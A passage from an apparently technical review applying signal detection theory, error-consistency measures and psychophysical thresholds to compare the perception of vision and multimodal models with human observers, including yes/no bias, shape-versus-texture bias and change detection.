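The curve also tests the assumption that the two bell curves are equally wide. When z(H) is plotted against z(F), the ROC becomes a straight line whose slope is the standard deviation without a signal divided by the standard deviation with one. If the signal curve is wider, the slope s is below 1, and d′ changes even when only the criterion moves. For example, an observer with a slope of 0.6 might cut its false-alarm rate from 31% to 7% simply by being stricter. If its d′ was 1.4 before, it would now be 1.8, although the observer sees no better. A measure that allows for this is

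d_a = √(2/(1 + s²)) × [z(H) − s·z(F)]

which reduces to d′ when s is 1.

For the LLaVA counts, a line through the "before" and "after" points has a slope of 0.56. If the model's own ROC has the same slope, the fix did not improve the model's sensitivity. Two points are too few to determine the ROC's slope, but the yes–no scores for the 3,000 questions could be enough.

Forced choice avoids much of the problem. For example, the observer sees two photographs and must say which one contains a dog. It should pick the photograph with more evidence of a dog. The difference in evidence has a mean of d′ and a standard deviation of √2, so the observer is right with probability Φ(d′/√2). With a d′ of 2.23, that is 94%, compared with 87% for yes/no questions at a neutral criterion. A readiness to say "yes" adds the same amount to both photographs and cancels out. A preference for the first photograph,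 or for the letter A, does not cancel, so the experimenter still has to swap positions and labels. The formula also assumes that the observer judges each photograph separately, which may not be true of a model that receives both in one prompt.

### Do multimodal models lean towards "yes"?

*VaPR* (2025) reports that standard versions of LLaVA-1.5, Qwen2-VL and Qwen2.5-VL favour "yes" on NaturalBench, a set of questions about pairs of similar images. After training on preferences between better and worse answers, the models said "no" more often than "yes". *VaPR* attributes the change to better perception and reasoning, but the share of "yes" answers cannot show this, because a higher criterion for answering "yes" would also reduce that share.

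Whether a model leans towards "yes" or "no" depends on the model and the task. The counts that Neuhaus and Hein give for 17 models on the popular version of POPE, with the original labels, correspond to d′ values between 2.4 and 2.7 but criteria (c) between −0.47 and +0.58. Only five of the models have a negative c, which indicates a lean towards "yes". The two models at the extremes, InternVL2.5-26B-MPO and PaliGemma2-10B, have almost the same accuracy (87.3% and 87.9%), but the first gave 319 false alarms and the second 39. Zhou's building inspector leaned heavily towards "no".

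*How Finely Can Vision-Language Models See Biology?* (Rayeed, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports d′ and c directly, which is still unusual. The researchers showed 18 open-weight models two animal photographs side by side and asked whether both showed the same individual. With randomly drawn pairs, Qwen3-VL-32B had a d′ of 0.70 and Qwen2.5-VL-3B had 0.66, but their accuracies were further apart, at 63.6% and 55.9%. An unbiased observer with a d′ of 0.66 would get about 63% right, so most of the accuracy gap comes from the smaller model's criterion.

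In the hard condition, Rayeed and colleagues used pairs of photographs that showed either two different animals that looked alike or the same animal looking different. d′ fell below zero in 17 of the 18 models, reaching as low as −0.93. An observer who guesses has a d′ of zero, so a negative value means that the models were using general resemblance, which now pointed to the wrong answer. A specialist re-identification model failed in the same way.

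The criterion, c, was negative in 17 of the 18 models and became more negative as the pairs got harder. Liu, Deng and Zach (2025), in *Energy-Guided Decoding for Object Hallucination Mitigation*, found a similar rise in "yes" answers as absent objects became more plausible. Models may fall back on "yes" when they are unsure, but c can also fall without any change in a model's cut-off, because it is measured from the midpoint between the two bell curves, which moves when the questions change. For example, InternVL2.5-26B had 1,402 hits in each of the three versions of POPE, which all use the same questions about present objects. Its false alarms rose from 60 with random absent objects to 229 with popular ones and 361 with objects that usually occur in such scenes, so its c fell from +0.12 to −0.24 to −0.40. The model could have kept the same cut-off throughout if the absent objects produced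 more evidence of being present.

Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Sensitivity or Criterion?* that criteria from different benchmarks are not comparable when the answer key is only "yes" or "no". They tested text models on whether a tool would help in a given situation, and used a rule to calculate the strength of the evidence for each question. Most models were too reluctant to say "yes".

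Dong and colleagues also reversed the question, for example by asking whether using the tool would be a mistake. This separates a high threshold for evidence from a bias toward the word "No". In four of the 16 models tested this way, the word bias explained nearly all of the apparent caution, while the other 12 stayed cautious without it. The same control would work for pictures. A model that says "yes" to both "Is there a dog?" and "Is the picture free of dogs?" probably has a word bias, although it could also be misinterpreting the negation.

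### Where the leaning comes from

One proposed cause, which Li and colleagues repeat from earlier work, is that developers fine-tuned these models mostly on examples whose correct answer was positive. A related idea is that the language part of the model tends to output "yes" whatever the picture shows. In support of this, Liu and colleagues found that "yes" was common even when they gave the models no image.

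A third explanation is that models give too little attention to the image compared with the text, where attention means the weights that determine how much each token contributes to the next step of processing. Chan and colleagues tested this in January 2026 by changing the attention weights in LLaVA-1.5-7B. They divided the input into the image, the user's question and a "system" part, which is everything before the image, such as the standard opening instructions. In the last eight of the model's 32 layers, they removed all attention to the system part and shared it between the image and the question.

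The model said "yes" less often on every benchmark, and accuracy rose on five of the six main ones. Giving the freed attention only to the question raised accuracy on NaturalBench from 60.2% to 67.5%, while giving it only to the image raised accuracy to 65.6%. This is evidence against the view that only the image receives too little attention.

Chan and colleagues suggest that the system part encourages the model to rely on coarse summaries of its input, and that the intervention gives it access to finer detail. If so, the intervention should raise sensitivity. Their accuracies and shares of "yes" answers are enough to calculate d′ and c, assuming that every answer was "yes" or "no".

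| Benchmark | Accuracy, before → after | d′, before → after | c, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| NaturalBench (similar images) | 60.2% → 66.0% | 1.05 → 0.93 | −1.21 → −0.48 |
| Winoground (captions differing in word order) | 53.4% → 57.9% | 0.84 → 0.51 | −1.82 → −0.71 |
| BEAF (objects edited out of photographs) | 83.7% → 88.4% | 2.21 → 2.30 | −0.28 → +0.28 |
| MME (mixed, much of it general knowledge) | 79.0% → 72.8% | 1.67 → 1.59 | +0.28 → +0.75 |

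The criterion moved a long way on all four, while d′ changed little or fell. A simpler account that fits these numbers is that the intervention made the model less likely to say "yes" everywhere. That helped where it had been saying "yes" too often and hurt on MME, where it already leaned towards "no". The hardest version of POPE is a partial exception, since d′ rose from 1.94 to 2.12. The experiment is good evidence that attention in the late layers affects the criterion, but it does not show why the model learned that pattern of attention, so the explanation from training data may also be right.

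### How far the comparison with a human observer holds

The most thorough test of signal detection theory on language models, *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (Cacioli, 2026), used only text. Cacioli preregistered his hypotheses and analyses, then asked three models 8,000 factual questions at each of seven temperatures, for a total of 168,000 trials. A correct answer counted as the signal, and the evidence was the average log-probability the model assigned to the tokens of its own answer.

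One study tested whether temperature works like a payoff in a human experiment. Paying people for hits makes them say "yes" more often without improving their eyesight, so a similar effect would move the criterion and leave the ROC curve unchanged. Temperature did move the criterion, but the area under the ROC curve also rose by 0.07 to 0.15 between the lowest and highest temperatures in all six combinations of model and question set. The models had not become more knowledgeable, and one model's accuracy fell from 59.2% to 33.6% over the same range. Higher temperatures changed the answers themselves and also spread out the log-probabilities, which separated right answers from wrong ones more clearly.

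The two evidence distributions had unequal widths in every condition. At a temperature of 1, the slopes ranged from 0.54 to 0.84, and those of the two instruction-tuned models were further from 1 than that of the untuned model. In human recognition memory, the slope is typically about 0.8. The slope of 0.56 that would explain away LLaVA's gain in d′ is therefore plausible, though vision models may not have the same slopes as text models answering trivia.

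Cacioli's temperature result applies only partly here. When a model answers a question about a picture with a single "yes" or "no", temperature doesn't change the picture and only divides the difference between the scores for the two answers. The pictures stay in the same order, so an ROC built from the undivided scores is identical at every temperature. A d′ calculated from sampled answers will still fall as the temperature rises, because random choice pulls both the hit rate and the false-alarm rate towards 50%. If the model reasons in writing first, temperature also changes the reasoning, and the problem Cacioli found returns.

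His study also casts doubt on what the evidence variable measures. These models generated the answers whose probability then served as evidence, whereas a person judging stripes does not produce the stripes. Log-probability hardly separated correct answers from the models' own wrong ones in most conditions, but it separated correct answers from randomly chosen wrong ones with a d_a between 1.7 and 3.4. The models' own errors were fluent, and log-probability rises with fluency as well as truth. A human check also found that the scoring program often marked correct answers wrong.

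Limiting the answer to "yes" or "no" reduces the fluency problem because the experimenter supplies both candidate answers, but it does not make the distribution of evidence bell-shaped. A test set that mixes large, obvious dogs with tiny, half-hidden ones could easily produce a distribution with two peaks, and d′ would then depend on the mix. The area under the ROC curve requires no assumption about the distribution's shape, so it is the safer summary when scores are available.

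Scores are often unavailable for commercial models, so an experimenter can instead ask for confidence ratings in words or use forced choice. Verbal ratings raise the separate question of whether a model can tell when it has not seen something. Forced choice needs items of the right difficulty. Cacioli's instruction-tuned models chose the correct one of four options on 94.5% and 97.5% of trials, so close to the ceiling that the d′ values were imprecise and did not match those from the other method. He recommends distractors hard enough to bring accuracy down to between 70% and 85%.

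## Do people and neural networks make the same recognition errors?

Sensitivity (d′) and criterion (c) describe how often an observer is wrong and in which direction, but not on which pictures. A person and a model with the same d′ and c could fail on entirely different pictures. The overlap between their errors affects how many of the model's mistakes a human checker can catch, since a person will not notice a mistake they would also make.

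Most of the evidence comes from object recognition experiments, many of them by a group at the University of Tübingen. The early experiments counted errors, and later ones also compared people's and networks' errors on each picture.

### Degraded photographs

In *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* (2018), Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues tested people and three convolutional networks on photographs degraded in 12 ways, including noise, blur, reduced contrast and rotation. The networks had been trained on ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 categories. People saw each picture for 200 milliseconds, followed by a patch of noise, and then clicked on one of 16 categories such as dog, car or chair. Most experiments had five or six observers, and the experiments together produced 82,880 trials.

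People and networks did about equally well when only the colours changed. People were slightly better at low contrast and much better with noise, blur and rotation. As the pictures got worse, the networks' errors also became concentrated in a few categories. Under strong noise, ResNet-152 labelled almost every picture a bottle, while people spread their answers fairly evenly over the 16 categories.

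Training on degraded pictures helped networks only narrowly. Those trained on a single type of degradation beat people on that type by a large margin. But when Geirhos and colleagues trained a network on eight kinds of picture and left out one kind of noise, it recognised only 11% to 14% of pictures with the missing kind (guessing would give about 6%). A network trained on that noise scored above 70%. The two kinds of noise they tested this way, random grey levels and scattered black and white pixels, look much alike to people. How similar pictures look to people was therefore a poor guide to where these networks would fail.

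### Shape or texture?

The networks' fragility may come from recognising objects by their surfaces rather than their outlines. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) tested this with 1,280 pictures in which the two cues conflict, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. They used only objects and textures that all four of their networks could classify when shown separately. Ten of the study's 97 observers saw these pictures, and were told that there was no right or wrong answer.

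The usual score is the shape bias, which *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) writes as

shape bias = N_shape / (N_shape + N_texture)

where N_shape and N_texture are the numbers of answers that match the object's shape and its texture. People had a shape bias of 95.9%. The networks ranged from 42.9% for AlexNet down to 17.2% for VGG-16, with ResNet-50 at 22.1%.

The bias depended on the training pictures. Geirhos and colleagues repainted ImageNet in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer indicated the category. A ResNet-50 trained on these pictures had a shape bias of 81%, and it performed better on almost every type of degradation except blur. They concluded that relying on shape makes a network more robust.

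*Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues, 2021) weakens that conclusion. It includes networks trained to resist adversarial pictures, which contain tiny changes designed to fool a network. The stronger this training, the higher the networks' shape bias, but the worse they did on ordinary degradations. Rotating a picture by 90 degrees cut their accuracy by 50%. The repainted pictures may therefore have helped because they were so varied, not only because they favoured shape.

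The shape bias score is also a poor measure of how well a model represents shape. It ignores every answer that matches neither cue, so a model that picks the shape on 10 pictures out of 100, the texture on 2 and something else on 88 has a shape bias of 83%. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* shows examples in which the "texture" carries outlines of the object it came from. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) removed the conflicting texture from the background while leaving the object's shape intact, and models' shape bias went up. People and networks were tested on the same pictures in 2018, so the difference between them still stands.

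*Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) found that standard vision encoders still rely more on texture than on shape when tested with small cue-conflict pictures. Adding language guidance during training shifted the encoders towards shape.

### Measuring whether errors coincide

Two observers who are both usually right will agree on most pictures even if their errors have nothing to do with each other. Error consistency corrects for this. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, adapted it from Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement between raters:

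κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

c_exp = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

Here c_obs is the share of pictures that both observers get right or both get wrong, p₁ and p₂ are the two observers' accuracies, and c_exp is the agreement expected if their errors were independent. κ is 0 when the errors coincide as often as chance would predict, negative when they coincide less often, and 1 when they fall on exactly the same pictures. Two observers who are both wrong count as agreeing even if one says "dog" and the other "oven".

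Suppose a person gets 90 of 100 pictures right, a model gets 80 right, and they agree on 80.

| | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Person right | 75 | 15 |
| Person wrong | 5 | 5 |

The expected agreement is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74, so κ is (0.80 − 0.74)/(1 − 0.74), or about 0.23. The two observers are both wrong on 5 pictures, compared with the 2 expected if their errors were independent.

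Geirhos and colleagues calculated κ for 16 ImageNet-trained networks, mostly using the human data from the texture study. On the cue-conflict pictures, the average κ was 0.331 between two people, 0.068 between people and ResNet-50, and 0.080 between people and AlexNet, a much older network. CORnet-S has feedback connections, and its developers had presented it as the best current model of object recognition in the primate brain, but its κ with people was 0.066. Its κ with ResNet-50 was 0.711, so its errors were much more like those of an ordinary network than those of people.

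The correct answer for the cue-conflict pictures was presumably the shape, so a network that relies on texture gets most of them wrong, and its low κ with people partly reflects its texture bias. But κ was also close to zero for line drawings, which have no texture. Silhouettes were the exception, because networks with higher ImageNet accuracy made more human-like errors on them.

### Larger training sets

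The 2021 study, *Partial success*, extended the comparison to 52 models and 17 sets of altered pictures, with 90 observers and 85,120 trials. Of those trials, 16,000 came from the texture study and used cue-conflict pictures, silhouettes and line drawings. Geirhos and colleagues could not use the 2018 data on degraded photographs because different observers had seen different pictures, so they collected new data with four observers for each type of degradation.

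The best models now matched or beat people on most of the 17 sets, and the size of the training set mattered most. These are some of the results, averaged over all the sets:

| Model | Training images | Accuracy | κ with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy Student | 300 million | 82.9% | 0.169 |
| ViT-L | 14 million | 73.3% | 0.206 |
| CLIP | 400 million | 70.8% | 0.281 |
| ResNet-50 | about 1 million | 55.9% | 0.208 |
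| AlexNet | about 1 million | 43.4% | 0.165 |

Noisy Student was the most accurate by far, but its errors were hardly more human-like than AlexNet's. CLIP, which learned to match images with text from the web, had the highest κ of all 52 models. The amount of data cannot fully explain this, since Noisy Student had nearly as much. Better labels do not seem to explain it either, because a ResNet-50 trained on labels from CLIP did not improve.

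The average also combines two different patterns. On sketches, silhouettes, line drawings, cue-conflict pictures and blurred pictures, people were still more accurate than the models, and the more accurate models made more human-like errors. On the other 12 sets, where models had overtaken people, the more accurate models did not make more human-like errors.

Models mostly made the same errors as one another, and the training data seem to be the main cause. On line drawings, ResNet-50 and VGG-16, which have different designs but were both trained on ImageNet, had a κ of 0.68. Two copies of ResNet-50, one trained on ImageNet and the other on its repainted version, had a κ of only 0.10. On silhouettes, the κ values for these two pairs were much closer, at 0.71 and 0.67. In 2016, RichardWebster and colleagues had suggested that training data also explained why their five networks had similar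 accuracy curves.

### How certain are these values?

The 2021 study reported its values of κ without confidence intervals, which can be wide. In the example with 100 pictures, the standard large-sample formula gives an interval from about 0 to 0.46, so the person and the model might share no more errors than expected by chance. With 1,000 pictures and the same proportions, the interval would be about 0.16 to 0.30.

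In *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025) bootstrapped the trials in the 2021 data to calculate confidence intervals. People still agreed with one another more than any model agreed with people, so the gap is probably real. But every model's interval overlapped with those of its neighbours in the ranking. The broad order was fairly stable. Kendall's τ, which compares two rankings, averaged 0.88 between the original and resampled rankings, so about 94% of pairs of models kept their order. The data can therefore separate the top of the ranking from the bottom, but not fifth place from eighth. On Brain-Score, a public ranking of models by their resemblance to the brain and to human behaviour, any of the top ten models on this measure could have been second.

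κ also depends on how well the two accuracies match, a problem that Klein and colleagues describe and that more trials would not solve. In the example, the model makes ten more errors than the person, so the two could agree on at most 90 pictures and κ could not exceed 0.62. If either observer never makes an error, κ is 0 whatever the other does. Noisy Student's low score may therefore partly reflect its accuracy. Pairs of people also tend to have similar accuracies, which favours a high κ between them and probably inflates the gap.

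They interpret κ by imagining that one observer copies the other's result on some share of the pictures and answers independently on the rest. If the two are equally accurate, κ equals that share. If their accuracies differ, the share that corresponds to a given κ depends on who copies whom. In the example, κ = 0.23 corresponds to a model that copies the person on 33% of the pictures, or to a person who copies the model on 19%. When the model copies a person who gets half of the pictures right, κ equals the copied share whatever the model's accuracy.

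Klein and colleagues recommend at least 1,000 trials per observer, with pictures hard enough that accuracy is about 75% and never above 90%.

### Where current models stand

Blur, noise and compression have become weaker tests, because models trained on pictures from the web have already seen them. For *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) designed six artificial distortions that are unlikely to occur online, such as rebuilding a picture as a mosaic of smaller photographs. They tested 19 people in 11,400 trials, as well as 58 vision models, and compared the best person with the best model for each distortion.

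People and the best model performed similarly when the picture had been turned into a mosaic, shifted by digital glitches or broken into vertical lines, though people did better on the strongest version of the lines. The model did much better when stickers or geometric shapes covered the object, or when the brightness changed from square to square. Error consistency (κ) between people and models ranged from 0 to 0.4, much as it had in 2021. Li and colleagues conclude that better models have become less human-like, but they give no confidence intervals for κ, and κ depends on accuracy, which would produce some of the same pattern.

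The best evidence on current multimodal models comes from Athreya and Malladi's *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026). They gave 80 of the original silhouettes to 45 models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and compared the answers with those of the ten people tested in 2018. The people were right 71.9% of the time, and 34 models did better. The average κ between two people was 0.489. Only four models, all commercial, reached that level, and Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest κ at about 0.59. The other 30 models that beat human accuracy had a median κ that was 78% of the human level.

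The gap has closed for a few models on one test, but these values are uncertain. The test used 80 pictures, far fewer than the recommended 1,000, and the interval for Claude Opus 4.6 includes the human level. κ between pairs of people also varies widely, from 0.150 to 0.812. The silhouettes have been public for years, so some models may have been trained on them. Such training could explain high accuracy more easily than a human-like pattern of errors.

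Accuracy did not reliably predict that pattern. In 37% of pairs of models, the more accurate one had the lower κ. Some models from the same companies as the four leaders matched them in accuracy but not in κ, so an overseer cannot infer from a developer's name or a high accuracy score whether a model will fail where people do.

People and models can also agree about what is in a picture while relying on different parts of it. *Evolution of Accuracy and Visual-Cognitive Errors in a Decade of Vision-Language AI* (2026) compared descriptions of scenes and found that multimodal models make fewer errors of every type than earlier models. The one type of error that remained common suggests that multimodal models sometimes use different parts of the picture than people do.

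### What makes a comparison fair?

In all these experiments, researchers had to decide how to give people and networks the same task, and critics disagree about what the results show.

Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, applies an old distinction from cognitive science. Competence is what a system knows or can do, and performance is what it shows under particular conditions. A person who misses an object in a picture flashed for a fifth of a second may recognise it easily with more time. A network may likewise fail because of its input size or its list of permitted answers. Firestone argues that experimenters should equalise such constraints before concluding that two systems differ in competence.

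Comparisons between people and networks depend on how long people see each picture. Geirhos and colleagues used a brief flash and a noise mask to limit feedback processing in the brain, because their networks passed each picture through their layers only once. That was a sensible match in 2018, but it makes less sense for a multimodal model that can reason about a picture at length. Ollikka and colleagues (2024) found that people beat deep networks at recognising objects in unusual poses if they have enough time. The human answers to the silhouettes also came from brief flashes, so the 34 models that beat them might not beat people who could take their time. People in the *LAION-C* experiment had 2.5 seconds per picture, which makes its results for models more convincing. Tests of reasoning models should include a condition in which people have no time limit.

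People and networks should also choose from the same answer options. Few people can name a hundred breeds of dog, so the Tübingen experiments used 16 everyday categories and translated the networks' 1,000 categories into those. The 2018 study of degraded photographs added up a network's probabilities for all the breeds, which gave "dog" an advantage over categories with few members. This may partly explain why the networks favoured "dog" for some degraded pictures. The later studies averaged the probabilities instead. With a multimodal model, the experimenter can list the 16 options in the question, as Athreya and Malladi did.

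Practice is harder to equalise between people and models. In the 2021 experiments, people had 320 practice trials with feedback on undistorted pictures, then saw distorted ones without feedback. A model may have seen millions of distorted pictures in training. When Li and colleagues trained one model on their own distortions, its accuracy on pictures covered with stickers rose from 24.6% to 67.4%. An experimenter should therefore use distortions that are new to both people and models, or give both the same few labelled examples.

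Testing people and machines on the same pictures may still be unfair if the way of choosing the pictures favours one side. Funke and colleagues (2020), in *Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines*, discuss an experiment in which Ullman and colleagues cropped or blurred photographs until most people could no longer recognise the object. At the last step, human accuracy fell by 0.71 on average, but the accuracy of machine vision algorithms fell by only 0.14. Ullman and colleagues inferred that people use features that the algorithms lack. But they had selected the pictures at the point where people failed. When Funke and colleagues chose the crops by where a network failed, the network's accuracy also dropped by a large amount, and the apparent difference did not hold up. Experimenters who select pictures using one observer's results should repeat the selection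 using the other's.

To help interpret results, they also recommend that experimenters isolate the property being compared, test whether a mechanism is necessary for a task or merely sufficient, try the mechanism on new kinds of pictures, and avoid assuming that the human way of solving a task is the only one.

Bowers and colleagues (2022) argue in *Deep problems with neural network models of human vision* that even a fair comparison on a benchmark reveals little about mechanism, because a model may predict human errors or brain activity for reasons unrelated to how people see. Error consistency is open to this objection. Athreya and Malladi show that it measures whether the same pictures are difficult for a model and for people, and a picture can be difficult for many reasons. Two quite different systems will both fail when an object is tiny or hidden, which is enough to raise κ above zero.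 Geirhos and colleagues had themselves said that similar errors are necessary but not sufficient for concluding that two systems use the same strategy.

Bowers and colleagues want researchers to test hypotheses as psychologists do, with experiments that change one feature at a time. The cue-conflict pictures are one way to do this, despite their flaws. An experimenter who finds a high κ can next guess which feature causes the shared errors, remove it from a set of control images, and see whether both observers' errors change together.

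Bowers and colleagues' criticism drew several responses. *Fixing the problems of deep neural networks will require better training data* (2023) proposes changes to data and learning algorithms as the remedy. Wichmann and Geirhos (2023), in *Are deep neural networks adequate behavioral models of human visual perception?*, agree that the networks are not yet adequate models of how people recognise objects, but consider them promising and valuable as scientific tools. They also argue that a model can be good in different ways, so researchers need to say what they want it for.

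This last point resolves part of the dispute. Explaining human vision requires the controlled experiments that Bowers and colleagues ask for, but an overseer who wants to know whether a human reviewer will catch a model's mistakes only needs to predict which pictures each will get wrong. κ is useful for that even if people and the model process images in completely different ways. The overseer should measure it on the kind of pictures the model will actually handle, and give the human participants as much time as the reviewers will have.

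## How fine are the differences that multimodal models can see?

A model can make the same recognition errors as people but see more fine detail than they do, or much less. Silhouettes and photographs of dogs have strong edges, so they reveal little about the faintest pattern or smallest change a model can detect, or the closest colours it can tell apart. Since 2025, several groups have measured these limits in multimodal models.

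### Faint patterns

Hernández-Cámara and colleagues measured the contrast sensitivity function of eight open-weight models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. Their images were 256 pixels square and contained random noise filtered to one spatial frequency, up to 32 cycles per degree of visual angle. For each frequency and each wording of the question, they fitted a Weibull curve to the model's answers at 160 contrasts to find the contrast at which it answered "yes" half the time. They averaged the results over the 25 wordings and compared them with a standard human curve, which peaks at 4 to 6 cycles per degree.

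| Model | Correlation with the human curve | Root-mean-square error |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 0.86 | 131.6 |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 0.84 | 131.6 |
| Magma-8B | 0.76 | 131.2 |
| InternVL2.5-4B | 0.69 | 125.2 |
| InternVL3-2B | 0.59 | 125.3 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 0.54 | 109.8 |
| InternVL3-8B | 0.37 | 126.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.31 | 130.6 |

The correlation compares the shapes of the two curves, and the error compares their heights, in units of sensitivity. No model did well on both, and the two whose curves have the most human-like shape have the largest errors. Four of the errors lie between 130.6 and 131.6, most likely because these models' sensitivities were tiny compared with the human ones, so the error consists almost entirely of the human curve. If so, Qwen2.5-VL-3B's curve has roughly the right shape but is far too low.

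The heights are the less trustworthy half of the result, because a 50%-yes threshold depends on the model's criterion, or how readily it says "yes". Suppose that a model's evidence for a pattern grows in proportion to contrast and that d′ reaches 1 at a contrast of 2%. If the model says "yes" to 16% of blank images, it will say "yes" half the time at 2% contrast, which gives a sensitivity of 50. A model with the same d′ at every contrast but only 2% false alarms would need 4% contrast, for a sensitivity of 25. With 31% false alarms, it would need only 1%, for a sensitivity of 100. The study did include blank images, since its lowest contrast was zero, but the fitted curve has no guess rate and so doesn't account for false alarms.

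A criterion that is equally strict at every fineness would lower the whole curve by the same factor and not change the correlation, but the criterion may well vary with fineness. Coarse noise in a small image looks like soft shading, so an observer could see it clearly and still deny that it is a "pattern". That would produce the low sensitivity to coarse patterns that most of the models showed. Large biases of this kind do occur in multimodal models. In *Human-Like Attention?*, Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2026) gave models and 1,250 people the same visual search displays. In difficult searches, the models leaned heavily towards answering "present" or "absent", whereas people took longer and stayed accurate when the target was missing.

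The spacing of the contrast levels also affects this comparison because it caps measurable sensitivity near 200. The human curve probably peaks above that, so even a model with perfect human eyesight could not have matched it.

Hernández-Cámara and colleagues also tested whether the curves predict anything besides answers about noise. They removed patterns of one fineness at a time from ordinary photographs, keeping the total distortion constant, and asked the models to classify the altered photographs. InternVL3-2B and InternVL3-8B lost the most accuracy when the missing patterns were those to which they were most sensitive, and adding noise of that fineness reduced accuracy even more. A habit of saying "yes" would not explain this, so these two curves probably reflect what the models see. However, both models are most sensitive in the middle of the range, which may be where photographs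 carry most of the information about objects, so a model with its peak elsewhere would make a better test.

The sensitivity may also be lost after the vision encoder. The same study tested CLIP and SigLIP 2, which score how well a caption fits an image and generate no text. When tested with pairs of captions such as "a flat image" and "an image with a pattern", they were more sensitive than the multimodal models and had much flatter curves. Many multimodal models use encoders of this type. However, choosing between captions has its own bias, because one caption may fit better on average whatever the image contains.

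### Thresholds without answers

Cai, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Do computer vision foundation models learn the low-level characteristics of the human visual system?*, avoided questions altogether. They gave 45 image encoders a plain grey field and the same field with a faint striped patch, and measured the angle between the two output vectors:

S = (1/π) arccos[F_T · F_R / (‖F_T‖ ‖F_R‖)]

Here F_T and F_R are the vectors for the image with and without the patch. S is 0 when the encoder treats the two images as identical. In an encoder with human-like sensitivity, all patterns that people can only just see should produce about the same S, whether coarse or fine, and S should rise with contrast above that threshold. Cai and colleagues scored each encoder by how well S followed contrast between half and twice the human threshold.

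None of the encoders followed the human curve for faint patterns on a plain background. DINOv2, which learned from images without labels or captions, responded most to patterns of medium coarseness, as people do, while OpenCLIP's responses were erratic. Agreement was much better for masking, in which a pattern becomes harder to see on top of a similar one. As the background pattern got stronger, the visibility of the added one fell at roughly the human rate in both DINOv2 and OpenCLIP. Both also partly reproduced contrast constancy, the human tendency to see clearly visible stripes as about equally strong whether they are coarse or fine. Cai and colleagues suggest that encoders learn about overlapping patterns but not about barely visible ones on plain grey because photographs are full of overlapping patterns and rarely contain the faint ones.

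*JLD* (October 2026) derives a measure of perceptual distance from a frozen encoder without fitting it to human judgements. Like human vision, the measure is less sensitive to fine diagonal stripes than to vertical or horizontal ones, and less sensitive to a pattern in a textured area than in a smooth one. But its sensitivity to differences in brightness peaks at coarser patterns than human sensitivity does, although where the peak falls depends partly on the assumed viewing distance.

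Feature distances don't depend on how a question is worded or on a response criterion, but they don't show what a model will report. An encoder has no internal noise, so any S above zero is detectable in principle and there is no natural threshold. Cai and colleagues could therefore compare the shape of an encoder's sensitivity with the human one, but not its level. They also changed the encoders to accept finer brightness steps than the 256 levels in ordinary image files allow, because the ordinary steps are often larger than human thresholds. This isolates the network but removes a limit that any deployed model has. They chose the angle over other distance measures because it agreed best with human data, which may make the encoders seem closer to human vision than they are.

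Testing a model's answers measures what an overseer will receive, but those answers depend on response criterion and wording as well as on what the model can see. To find where sensitivity is lost, an experimenter would have to examine both the answers and the image vectors of one model. If the vectors for a striped and a blank image differ clearly and the model still answers "no pattern", the fault lies in a later stage of processing, as it did in *ResVision*, where a classifier could count objects that the model could not.

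### Noticing a change

Overseers more often need a model to detect changes between two pictures than to detect stripes on grey. Chen and colleagues measured just noticeable differences with 489,065 altered images made from 21,598 originals. They blurred, darkened or compressed the originals, covered small areas, added faint watermarks, or moved a virtual camera. Most changes ranged in strength from level 1 to 50, but JPEG compression went up to 100. The table gives the average level at which 12 people and three of the 20 models first detected a change.

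| Change | People | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Qwen2.5-VL-72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blur | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 2.9 |
| Camera angle | 1.1 | 1.5 | 1.3 | 5.5 |
| JPEG compression (of 100) | 52.7 | 41.3 | 44.4 | 97.2 |
| Brightness | 8.9 | 20.3 | 19.7 | 32.6 |
| Contrast | 3.4 | 15.0 | 15.6 | 29.4 |
| Noise | 2.2 | 7.8 | 8.7 | 12.8 |
| Covered patch | 1.0 | 8.9 | 8.4 | 11.7 |
| Text watermark | 1.7 | 25.2 | 20.4 | 29.6 |

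People noticed when a picture became about 15% darker, while Gemini 2.0 Flash needed a change of about 34%. People could see a patch measuring 1% of the picture's dimensions, while the best models needed one measuring nearly 5%. The gap was widest for text watermarks, which people noticed at less than 2% opacity and the two best models noticed at 20% to 25%. A model used to check documents for tampering would miss many changes that a person would catch.

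The near-human results for blur and camera angle are weak evidence that the best models can see differences as fine as people can. Both detected a change at or near level 1, the lowest on the scale, so the test was too easy to separate them. Finding out which is more sensitive to blur would require testing weaker blur.

People also had the advantage of flicker, which makes small changes easier to notice. They moved a slider until they saw the picture flicker, so the two versions presumably alternated in the same place, whereas the models received two separate pictures. People's lead would probably shrink if they had to compare pictures side by side.

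JPEG compression is the exception, since GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and two InternVL2.5 models noticed it earlier than people despite the flicker. These models may be more sensitive than people to the blocky traces it leaves. But Chen and colleagues' upward search stops when the model answers "yes" and includes no identical pairs, so a model biased towards answering "yes" to questions about compression would get the same result. In a pilot experiment on contrast, Qwen2.5-VL-3B reported a difference for 75% to 97% of pairs, depending on the range of levels. Yet in the main experiment it first noticed a change in contrast at level 36. The two results are hard to reconcile, and only trials with identical pictures could show how much of either is due to bias.

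In another pilot, Chen and colleagues compared the encoders' vectors for 50 photographs with their vectors for versions of the same photographs with altered contrast. On average, the vectors were slightly closer to the originals after a level-10 change than after a level-5 change. This may be one reason why a model can detect a small change but miss a larger one.

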